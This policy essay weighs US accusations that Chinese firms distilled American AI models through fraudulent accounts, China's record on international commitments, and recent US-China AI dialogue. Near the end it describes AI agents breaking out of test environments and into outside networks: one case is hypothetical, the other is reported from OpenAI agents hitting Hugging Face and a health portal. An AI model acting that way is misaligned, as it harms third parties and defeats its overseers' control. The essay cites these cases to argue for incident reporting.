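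On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. According to the advisory, the companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and spread their traffic over many providers so that no single one would notice. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this.

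Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It identified the companies through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. In September it accused seven companies, the original three plus Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table combines the February figures with the September figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

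| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused of running a proxy service through a shell company |

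The most damaging allegation, made by Anthropic, is that Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, in one such request, a user Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese army asked about a person tracked by surveillance cameras in Chengdu.

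Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it gains if people believe the accusations. Its totals also depend on what it detects, and some of the growth since February may come from better detection. The agencies' advisory is careless in places. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. Still, the agencies and Anthropic accuse five of the same companies, and the methods they describe match closely. Large-scale distillation through disguised accounts very probably happened, though the exact figures are uncertain.

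### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry answered the advisory the next day. Chen and Li report that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry told the United States to stop "smearing China", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. In July the commerce ministry had already said that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

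The ministry is right that distillation is standard practice. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and developers routinely apply it to their own models. It is also not illegal, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV. Some Chinese researchers have openly described distilling American models, including an Alibaba team in a paper published in April 2025. But Americans complain mainly about fake accounts, hidden locations and the breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing models, and the ministry's defense does not answer that complaint. Anyone can download Chinese open-weight models for free, so an American company would seldom need a false identity to learn from them.

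Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to an American official cited by Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

### Terms of service and treaties

Cheating on this scale by Chinese companies does not show that Beijing would cheat on an AI treaty. The companies broke rules that their American rivals had written for their own benefit. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer could not have got permission. Beijing had not signed any agreement, so it broke no promise by allowing its companies to violate a foreign competitor's terms of service.

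American developers have also taken training material without permission. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. AI companies in both countries seem willing to break other people's rules when the data is valuable enough.

The affair is much better evidence of how companies would behave under a limit they disliked. If the accusations are right, some of China's most prominent developers used elaborate deception for many months to get around a restriction on something they badly wanted. Anthropic named Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax in February and accused all three again in September, so being caught did not stop them. They had little reason to stop, because Washington had not sanctioned any company over distillation by mid-September, according to NDTV. A cap on compute or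 on self-improving AI would similarly tempt companies to cheat, so it would need inspections and punishments from the start.

Beijing would have to impose most of those punishments, and its role in the distillation affair is unclear. The American agencies allege only that Beijing probably knew about it, and they published no evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents and found that Chinese policy encourages distillation to put cheap AI into factories, but does not direct companies to copy American models. Most governments would be expected to tolerate a practice that helps their national champions at a rival's expense, and Beijing gives up little by doing so. Under a treaty, it would have to punish those companies for an advantage that China wanted.

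Beijing may soon have its own reasons to intervene. Requests that pass secretly through Claude can put Chinese military and police information on American servers, and a Shanghai lawyer quoted by NDTV expects such leaks to lead to targeted crackdowns. One of Reuters' sources says Chinese developers have also asked the industry ministry where the line falls between ordinary use of foreign models and organised collection of their output. If the ministry draws that line and punishes a company as important as Alibaba or Moonshot for crossing it, Americans will have their first good example of Beijing enforcing a limit on frontier developers that mainly benefits the United States.

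## China's record of keeping international commitments

Beijing had promised nothing about distillation, so that affair does not show whether it keeps its promises. It has made many promises in other fields. People who expect defection choose Hong Kong and the South China Sea as examples, while people who expect cooperation choose the ozone layer. A fairer test is to examine promises that resemble a limit on frontier AI, whether or not Beijing kept them. In these cases, Beijing told foreigners that it would hold back something of economic, military or political value, and they had to find out whether it did. Agreements on AI itself, such as the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, are too new to have much of a record.

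### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The transcript in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) shows that the pledge left out ordinary spying on governments and armies, and that the word "knowingly" let either side disown its hackers. There were no inspections, so detection was left to the victims, security companies and intelligence agencies. According to Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, the two governments planned to meet twice a year to review how well they answered each other's requests for help.

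At first China appeared to be keeping the promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (June 2016), which reported that breaches by groups based in China had fallen by 90 per cent in two years. The figure came from FireEye, an American security company that had tracked 72 such groups since early 2013. FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

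But the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) attributes it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of Chinese hacking units, and American pressure. The Justice Department had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and Washington was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. The promise may have prolonged the decline. FireEye could also see only part of the hacking, mostly on its customers' networks, and one sceptic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* called the sample small. It would also have been hard to tell whether hackers had stopped or had become more careful.

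Some groups certainly had not stopped. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 break into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. Whether that broke the promise depends on who wanted the data, since navigation software is useful to both missile designers and commercial firms. A senior American official was not yet ready to say China was fully complying, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

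In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men, who it said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, with hacking firms that manage other companies' computer systems and, through them, clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that this violated China's 2015 commitment against commercial cybertheft, and that many of the victims were in industries China had chosen for promotion. Britain accused China of breaking similar promises to Britain and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). Beijing denied the charges, which no court has tested. In 2024 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) concluded that China had become even more aggressive in using cybertheft to acquire foreign technology.

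Beijing probably broke the promise, since the American accusations are consistent and come from several governments. Before that, it at least reduced the hacking for a time, while there was a credible threat of sanctions.

### The ozone treaty and the gas that came back

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, gave developing countries until 2010 to stop producing CFCs, gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and insulating foam. China joined in 1991. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes a strong record until 2018, helped by a fund that richer countries pay into. Governments report their own production under the treaty, but scientists can check the totals against measurements of the air.

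*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the concentration of CFC-11 had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. It calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although changes in the atmosphere might account for up to half of the increase. The most likely explanation was unreported new production, and measurements in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia as the source.

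Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then bought samples in China and found CFC-11 in the chemicals that small factories used to make foam. They thought the factories used it to save money. China had tightened its building standards and was phasing out the legal substitute, which had become expensive.

Chinese officials responded with both denial and enforcement. In July 2018 Chinese delegates at a treaty meeting condemned the campaigners' "baseless accusations". Within weeks the environment ministry promised to prosecute offenders and admitted that illegal producers were hard to find because they hid their operations, according to Euronews (2018). The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production* describes a letter in which the Chinese embassy in London acknowledged that inspectors had found CFC-11 at one of the 19 accused firms and had uncovered two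 illegal producers. In November the Chinese delegation told the other parties that the country's monitoring system was "extremely weak".

The next year, scientists located much of the source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. It estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, and it came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. In response, a centre under the environment ministry said that significant use of CFC-11 in China was "impossible" because a national campaign had found no large-scale use (Hou, 2019, *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*). The ministry's own figures suggest that its inspectors were missing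 nearly all of the CFC-11. In the cases they uncovered between 2010 and mid-2018, they seized 84 tonnes, according to China Daily, which is little more than 1 per cent of one year's extra emissions.

By 2019, eastern China's CFC-11 emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, less than before the illegal production began. China's environment ministry had inspected more than 1,000 companies, given its officers portable detectors and offered rewards to informants. A document that the Ozone Secretariat circulated in 2019 mentions training for 370 local enforcement officers. Production seems to have fallen during 2017 and 2018, so part of the decline may have come before the scientists published anything. Old foam in eastern China may still hold up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11, which will leak out for decades.

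There is no good evidence that the central government approved of the illegal production. Yang blames small workshops that regulators had no reason to watch, since nobody expected a banned gas to return. China never received a formal penalty.

Results for other gases are mixed. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, present the phase-out of CFC-12 as a success. But *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* finds that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that can also be used to make CFCs. The treaty permits its use as an ingredient in other chemicals, so these emissions alone do not prove a violation.

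The most awkward case for Beijing is HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of refrigerant manufacturing. Since 2021, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required China to destroy it "to the extent practicable". China reported emissions of 900 tonnes for 2023. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimates the figure for eastern China alone at about 5,600 tonnes, based on measurements from South Korea.

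In 2010 and 2011, when companies earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 and outsiders verified the work, developing countries, mostly China, reported destroying nearly 10,000 tonnes a year, and global emissions roughly matched the reports. Emissions began to exceed the reported levels in 2015, as governments began to report much more destruction without those checks. The cause could be exaggerated reports of destruction or an unidentified source. North-western European countries also emitted more than they reported, though the amounts were tiny. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* says that China may be violating the amendment, but the word "practicable" would make that hard to prove. Emissions from eastern China have fallen from a peak of 8,000 tonnes in 2019, and in February 2026 the ministry tightened its rules on by-products,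 according to IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* (2026).

### Trade promises and trade rulings

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 on more demanding terms than most earlier members had accepted. It kept the commitments that were easiest to measure. Its average tariff fell from about 15 per cent to below 10 per cent, and it repealed or rewrote thousands of laws and regulations.

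China did much worse on promises about how the state would behave. It agreed not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest, but American and European firms kept complaining of informal pressure to do so. USTR found in 2024 that China had dropped some of these practices and kept many others. WTO members must also report their subsidies, but China did not submit its first report until 2006 and did not cover local governments until 2016. Chinese officials reply that the country has fulfilled its accession commitments and that Washington now dislikes an economic system it knew about when it agreed to the terms.

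When China has lost a case at the World Trade Organization, it has usually changed the rule in question. In 2014 it lost a dispute over its limits on rare earth exports, and the following year it removed the quotas and export taxes. A decade later it restricted rare earth exports again, this time through licences that it justified on security grounds. Compliance can also come too late to be of much use. A panel ruled against Chinese restrictions on foreign payment card companies in 2012, but American Express did not get a licence to process payments in yuan until 2020, when Chinese payment apps already dominated the market.

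The trade agreement that Trump and Beijing signed in January 2020 set the clearest numerical targets of all. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Public trade statistics show that it bought less than 60 per cent of the total purchases it had promised. The pandemic was partly to blame, and many economists had thought the targets unrealistic from the start.

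### Weapons treaties

China has been a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. It declared its former production sites, and international inspectors confirmed their destruction and have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times since. The US State Department still refuses to certify that China complies, because of Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. Beijing rejects the accusation. The convention lets any member demand an inspection at short notice, which might settle the matter, but no government has ever used that power.

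The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In its compliance reports, the United States expresses concern about research at Chinese military medical institutes and doubts that China has eliminated an earlier weapons programme. China says it never had one and calls the reports groundless. It also points out that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have created inspections. Without inspectors, outsiders cannot tell who is right.

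China's nuclear record has improved since the 1990s. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but within a few years a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for machines that enrich uranium. Washington decided that it lacked evidence that the central government had deliberately approved the sale, and imposed no sanctions. In May 1996 Beijing promised not to help nuclear facilities that lacked international safeguards. The American agencies that say Beijing probably knew about distillation also have trouble proving what the government knew about a company's conduct.

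China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and muffling the explosion to escape detection. China denied this. The organisation that runs the treaty's sensors said they had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but they are not designed to detect very small or well-muffled explosions.

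No treaty caps the size of China's nuclear arsenal, which the Pentagon estimated at more than 600 warheads in 2024, about three times its estimate for 2020. China has openly refused to join talks on a cap because the American and Russian arsenals are several times larger. This suggests that Beijing would sooner reject an AI limit that kept it in second place than sign one and cheat.

### The Spratly Islands and Hong Kong

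At the press conference where he made the hacking promise, Xi also spoke about the artificial islands China was building in the Spratlys, a disputed group in the South China Sea. He said the construction did not target any country and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization." In December 2016 the think tank CSIS published satellite images of what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns on all seven Chinese outposts. By 2018 American officials were reporting missiles on the three largest.

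Chinese officials answered that China had a right to defend its own territory, that defensive equipment did not amount to militarisation, and that American warships were the real military presence. Xi had only stated an intention in a speech, and Obama had only expressed concern, so there was no agreement to break. But anyone who had relied on Xi's words would have been badly misled, and negotiators would be unwise to accept a similar statement about AI without defining its terms.

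China made a far more formal promise on Hong Kong in the Joint Declaration of 1984, a treaty with Britain that both governments registered with the United Nations. It promised that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy, its own courts and its existing freedoms for 50 years after Britain left in 1997. For about two decades China broadly kept to this, though disputes over elections were frequent and in 2015 several Hong Kong booksellers disappeared into mainland custody. After mass protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law without going through Hong Kong's legislature. In 2021 it cut the legislature's directly elected seats from half of the total to 20 out of 90. Britain declared China to be in continuing breach of the treaty.

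Beijing says that the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration gave Britain no right to supervise Hong Kong after 1997, and that the 2020 national security law restored order. In 2017, a foreign ministry spokesman had already called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance. That position is hard to reconcile with a promise of 50 years, and it should worry anyone who wants a long agreement with China. On the other hand, the 2019 protests threatened the Party's control of Chinese territory, which it has long treated as more important than its reputation abroad.

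### Detection, cost and the form of the promise

| Commitment | Clarity | How others could check | Cost to Beijing of complying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Moderate; motive is hard to prove | Victims, security firms, spies | High | Fewer intrusions for a time; probably broken later |
| CFC-11 ban | High | Air measurements | Low | Illegal private production, then a clean-up |
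| HFC-23 destruction | Low; "practicable" | Air measurements | Low to moderate | Emissions far above China's reports |
| WTO tariff cuts | High | Published tariffs | Moderate | Kept |
| WTO rules on state conduct | Low | Complaints by companies | High | Partly kept |
| WTO rulings | High | Published rules | Usually moderate | Mostly obeyed, sometimes late |
| Purchases from the US, 2020 | High | Trade statistics | Moderate | Missed |
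| Chemical weapons | High, except for dual-use research | Inspectors | Low | Old sites destroyed; research disputed |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Spies only | Unknown | Disputed |
| Nuclear exports | High | Spies, some inspections | Moderate | Early violation by a state firm; better since |
| Nuclear test ban (signed, not ratified) | High | Sensors, weak for tiny tests | Moderate | Disputed |
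| Spratly statement, 2015 | Low | Satellites | High | Not followed |
| Hong Kong, 1984 | Moderate | Open to view | Low, then high | Broadly kept for two decades, then broken |

In this table, whether a promise was legally binding predicts little about whether China kept it. China broke the Hong Kong treaty, which was binding, but may have followed the hacking pledge, a political statement, for a couple of years. How much China had to give up is a better predictor. It mostly kept its word when it had little to lose by doing so, and the clearest failures, in Hong Kong and the Spratlys, came where the leadership thought territory or its own authority was at stake.

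Detection mattered, but it was seldom enough. Events in Hong Kong were public, and satellites photographed the Spratly guns soon after they appeared. This made little difference because even certain detection does not deter violations if the penalty is small, as in the earlier payoff example. The WTO could authorise other countries to retaliate, and China usually obeyed its rulings. Washington was openly preparing sanctions before China made its hacking promise. With CFC-11, the threat was mainly to China's reputation, and that was enough because a few small foam factories were worth so little to Beijing.

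Thirteen promises are too few to prove any of this. The ratings for clarity and cost are judgements, and someone who knows how a case ended can easily decide that the cost must have been high. Undiscovered violations would look like compliance, so the record may overstate China's compliance most where detection was weakest. Timing is another possible explanation, since several of the worst failures came after 2016, as Xi tightened his control and relations with Washington deteriorated. A promise made today might therefore fare worse than the average of the past 40 years. The cases do rule out the simplest claims, that Beijing breaks every promise and that signing a treaty is enough to make it comply.

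### The closest precedents for an AI limit

The hacking pledge most closely matches the incentives Beijing would face under an AI agreement. It required Beijing to give up a secret source of technological advantage over its main rival, and to restrain people whose links with the state were often unclear. It also restricted some uses of hacking but not others, much as an AI agreement might allow models for medicine but not for cyberattacks. The outcome is discouraging for any AI deal that depends on trust alone.

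Violations of a limit on AI training would be harder to detect than violations of the hacking pledge. Hackers leave traces in their victims' networks that the victims can study, whereas a company could break a training limit entirely inside a Chinese data centre. The gain from cheating might also be much larger than the value of stolen designs. But a limit on AI might protect Beijing from a danger it fears, which the hacking pledge did not do.

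HFC-23 is the better guide to what would happen if China reported its own compute. The gas comes from large, known factories, just as frontier models come from large data centres. Reported emissions matched the world's emissions while companies were paid to destroy the gas and outsiders checked the work, but not after the payments and checks ended. Some factories also made extra gas in order to be paid for destroying it. An AI agreement that rewarded companies for shutting down chips would have to guard against similar abuse.

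The CFC-11 case is more encouraging about Beijing's willingness to act against Chinese businesses after foreigners produce evidence than about how quickly violations are found. Emissions began to rise in 2013, but scientists did not publish the discovery until 2018 and took another year to locate the source. If AI cheating went unnoticed for as long, it could reverse even the lead of up to two years that Anthropic hopes for. Scientists could also measure CFC-11 without China's permission because it drifted to a South Korean island, whereas a training run releases nothing comparable. AI should be easier to police in one respect, because a small workshop can make CFC-11 but cannot train a frontier model.

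The Biological Weapons Convention covers research that looks much like legitimate work, and it gives nobody the right to inspect that research. China has been a member for four decades, yet Beijing and Washington still accuse each other of violations. A ban on recursive self-improvement that didn't give inspectors access to laboratories would probably lead to similar disputes.

### Why Beijing has doubts about Washington

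The American record includes reversals of policies Obama supported at the 2015 press conference. There he promoted a plan to cut emissions from power stations and repeated a pledge of $3 billion to help poorer countries with climate change. He and Xi also welcomed the new nuclear agreement with Iran, and Xi called on all parties to implement it fully. The Trump administration repealed the power station plan and stopped the climate payments after $1 billion. In May 2018 it left the Iran agreement while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits.

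Other withdrawals include:

- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia, in 2002
- the Paris climate agreement, in 2020 and, after President Biden had rejoined it, again in 2026
- the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, in 2019, after Washington accused Russia of cheating
- the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights, in 2020

Most of these withdrawals were legal. The arms control treaties let a party leave after giving notice, and leaving openly is much less dangerous to the other side than cheating in secret. Leaving can also be reasonable, as with the missile treaty, which Russia had very probably broken. Leaving the Iran deal came closest to defection, because the United States abandoned its side of a bargain that Iran was keeping.

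Beijing also accuses Washington of breaking commitments. In a joint communiqué of 1982, the United States said that it intended gradually to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. It has since sold Taiwan many billions of dollars' worth of weapons, and says the reduction always depended on China's peaceful conduct. Chinese officials find this explanation unconvincing, just as Americans reject China's argument that placing guns on the Spratly Islands is not militarisation. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the organisation's rules. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because Washington had blocked the appointment of its judges, so the ruling never took effect.

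These examples affect what Beijing can expect from an AI agreement, though they do not excuse Chinese violations. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which few agreements with China could win. A president can make a weaker agreement alone, but the next president can cancel it. Beijing therefore has to estimate the chance of American restraint across several administrations.

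A deal could be structured to reduce the problem. If China had to dismantle data centres in return for ten years of American restraint, it would make most of its concessions before it knew whether Washington would stay in the deal. If both governments instead renewed the limits every year and made similar concessions, China would have less to lose from an American election. This arrangement would also protect Americans if Beijing later decided that the agreement no longer bound it.

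## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI and whether it could be checked

A limit on frontier AI, renewable each year, would go far beyond anything Washington and Beijing have agreed to so far. Between 2024 and 2026 they agreed to hold talks, warn each other of accidents and keep people in charge of certain military decisions. None of these agreements restricts how capable a model may become or gives either side the right to inspect anything.

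### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI at their San Francisco summit in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese account of the meeting. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North America department, chaired it with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the industry and science ministries also sent officials, so most of the bodies that would have to enforce a Chinese limit on AI attended.

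Each side explained how it saw the risks. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules and objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, while the Americans raised China's misuse of the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

The most specific promise on AI from the Biden years concerned nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make the decision to use them, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. The promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. It also left the difficult cases open. A president who has a few minutes to accept or reject a computer's warning of an attack is formally in control, but may in practice do whatever the computer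 recommends.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. A foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards that they had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says the idea had been discussed but not yet formalised.

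China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, which the 2024 Geneva talks were not part of. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent led the session, so trade negotiators had replaced the diplomats who met in Geneva.

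This change has advantages for anyone who wants a serious agreement. He sits on the Politburo and can speak for more of the system than Yang could, and both men can offer concessions outside AI. But AI talks held within a trade negotiation may stop when that negotiation does. The two countries extended their trade truce by only two months past its expiry on 10 November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

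### The two September texts

Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the first written commitments of this new round. Xinhua published the Chinese list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House published the American version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI.

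| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

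The two governments' texts match closely, which is a good sign, because governments often publish very different accounts of the same summit. Both governments promise talks and a channel, and neither mentions limits, inspections or export controls.

The two governments' accounts differ mainly over Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". According to Mint, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and it continued to write "AI". The wording hardly matters for a hotline, but it could matter a great deal for a limit, because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while Trump uses it for the whole field. A ban on superintelligence could therefore cover every chatbot in America or no existing system, depending on which meaning applied.

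Trump made clear that he thought he had conceded little. The day after Xi left, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led China in AI by a year or more.

### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If Chinese regulators learned from this how to test for loss of control, they could fill a gap in their own rules without either country giving anything up.

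Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control (Global Times, 2026). At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account of their meeting says Trump also called for cooperation, but it describes no agreed safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

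The American side reported two further commitments the next day. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA did not find this in any written statement from the talks, and the Chinese account mentions human control of AI but not the military. Trump then told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

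Trump's remarks are compatible, since he can oppose global rules and still want a private arrangement with Xi, but they are a change from September. In public, at least, Xi asked for coordination in Shenzhen, while Trump had spent the autumn refusing to slow down. This counts somewhat against the claim that Chinese reluctance is the main obstacle, though asking for coordination in general terms commits Xi to very little.

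It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. No public account of a session on that date seems to have appeared by 5 December. The Korea Times had read the American wording as referring to the Shenzhen summit, so Washington could claim that the leaders' conversation there was enough. That would barely keep the promise, because the presidents would not have time to compare testing methods in an hour.

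The new American chip rule may have raised tensions between Washington and Beijing. The Commerce Department announced it on 16 November, and it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (2026). The rule requires a licence for chips sent to five countries but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The foreign ministry also objected.

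The rule broke no promise, since Washington had made none about chips, and Beijing did not cancel the summit over it. In the published Chinese account of the meeting, which does not mention chips, Xi asks both sides to manage the differences they cannot yet resolve. This is modest evidence that Beijing will discuss AI safety while export controls are in force, even though its spokesmen say trust must come first. The evidence will be weaker if the session on 27 November turns out not to have happened.

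### What would count as a breach

| Undertaking | Form | Keeping it | Breaking it | Could the other side tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Statement by both leaders | A person makes every decision to use a nuclear weapon | A government lets software order a launch | Hardly, without a spy or a defector |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Both written texts | Officials meet and exchange information | One side cancels or sends nobody with authority | Yes |
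| Incident channel, 2026 | Both written texts | Each side names contacts and sends prompt warnings | One side knows of a serious incident and stays silent | Sometimes, after the event |
| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | Bessent's spoken account | Undefined | Undefined | No |
| "Joint guardrails", 2026 | Trump's announcement | Nothing to keep yet | Nothing to break yet | Not applicable |

The military understanding would affect far more than the nuclear one, because armies already use AI to find targets and sort intelligence. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. A commander could say that a human was involved whether he approved each strike or only the whole operation. As it stands, either army could change nothing and still claim to be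 complying.

Of the five, the incident channel is the best early test of Chinese and American good faith, because it requires specific acts and a failure to perform them may become known.

### A case for the incident channel

An AI agent that a developer in Chengdu is testing could escape its test environment, guess a password and enter the network of a hospital in Ohio. Something similar has already happened between friendly countries. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Australia found that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the US government's overseas broadcaster.

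The developer has to report an incident first, because nobody else may know whose agent caused it. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could warn each other, both would need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. China has part of such a system, since the CAC sets a four-hour deadline for reporting larger cybersecurity incidents. It is less clear whether that rule covers damage a company's agent does on somebody else's network abroad.

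If the countries were reversed, the American developer might have far longer to report the incident. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A warning that took 15 days to reach a Chinese hospital would come too late to help.

The next decision is whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Neither September text defines an incident, and descriptions of what would count differ. Triolo expects that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country would be one trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. According to Lim and Kok, Bessent described the American proposal of 20 September as covering incidents that could threaten national security.

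| What the agent does in Ohio | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | Threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a staff rota and leaves | Warn | Stay silent | Probably stay silent |
| Locks patient records, so that ambulances go elsewhere | Warn | Warn | Unclear |
| Moves on from the hospital to the regional power grid | Warn | Warn | Warn |

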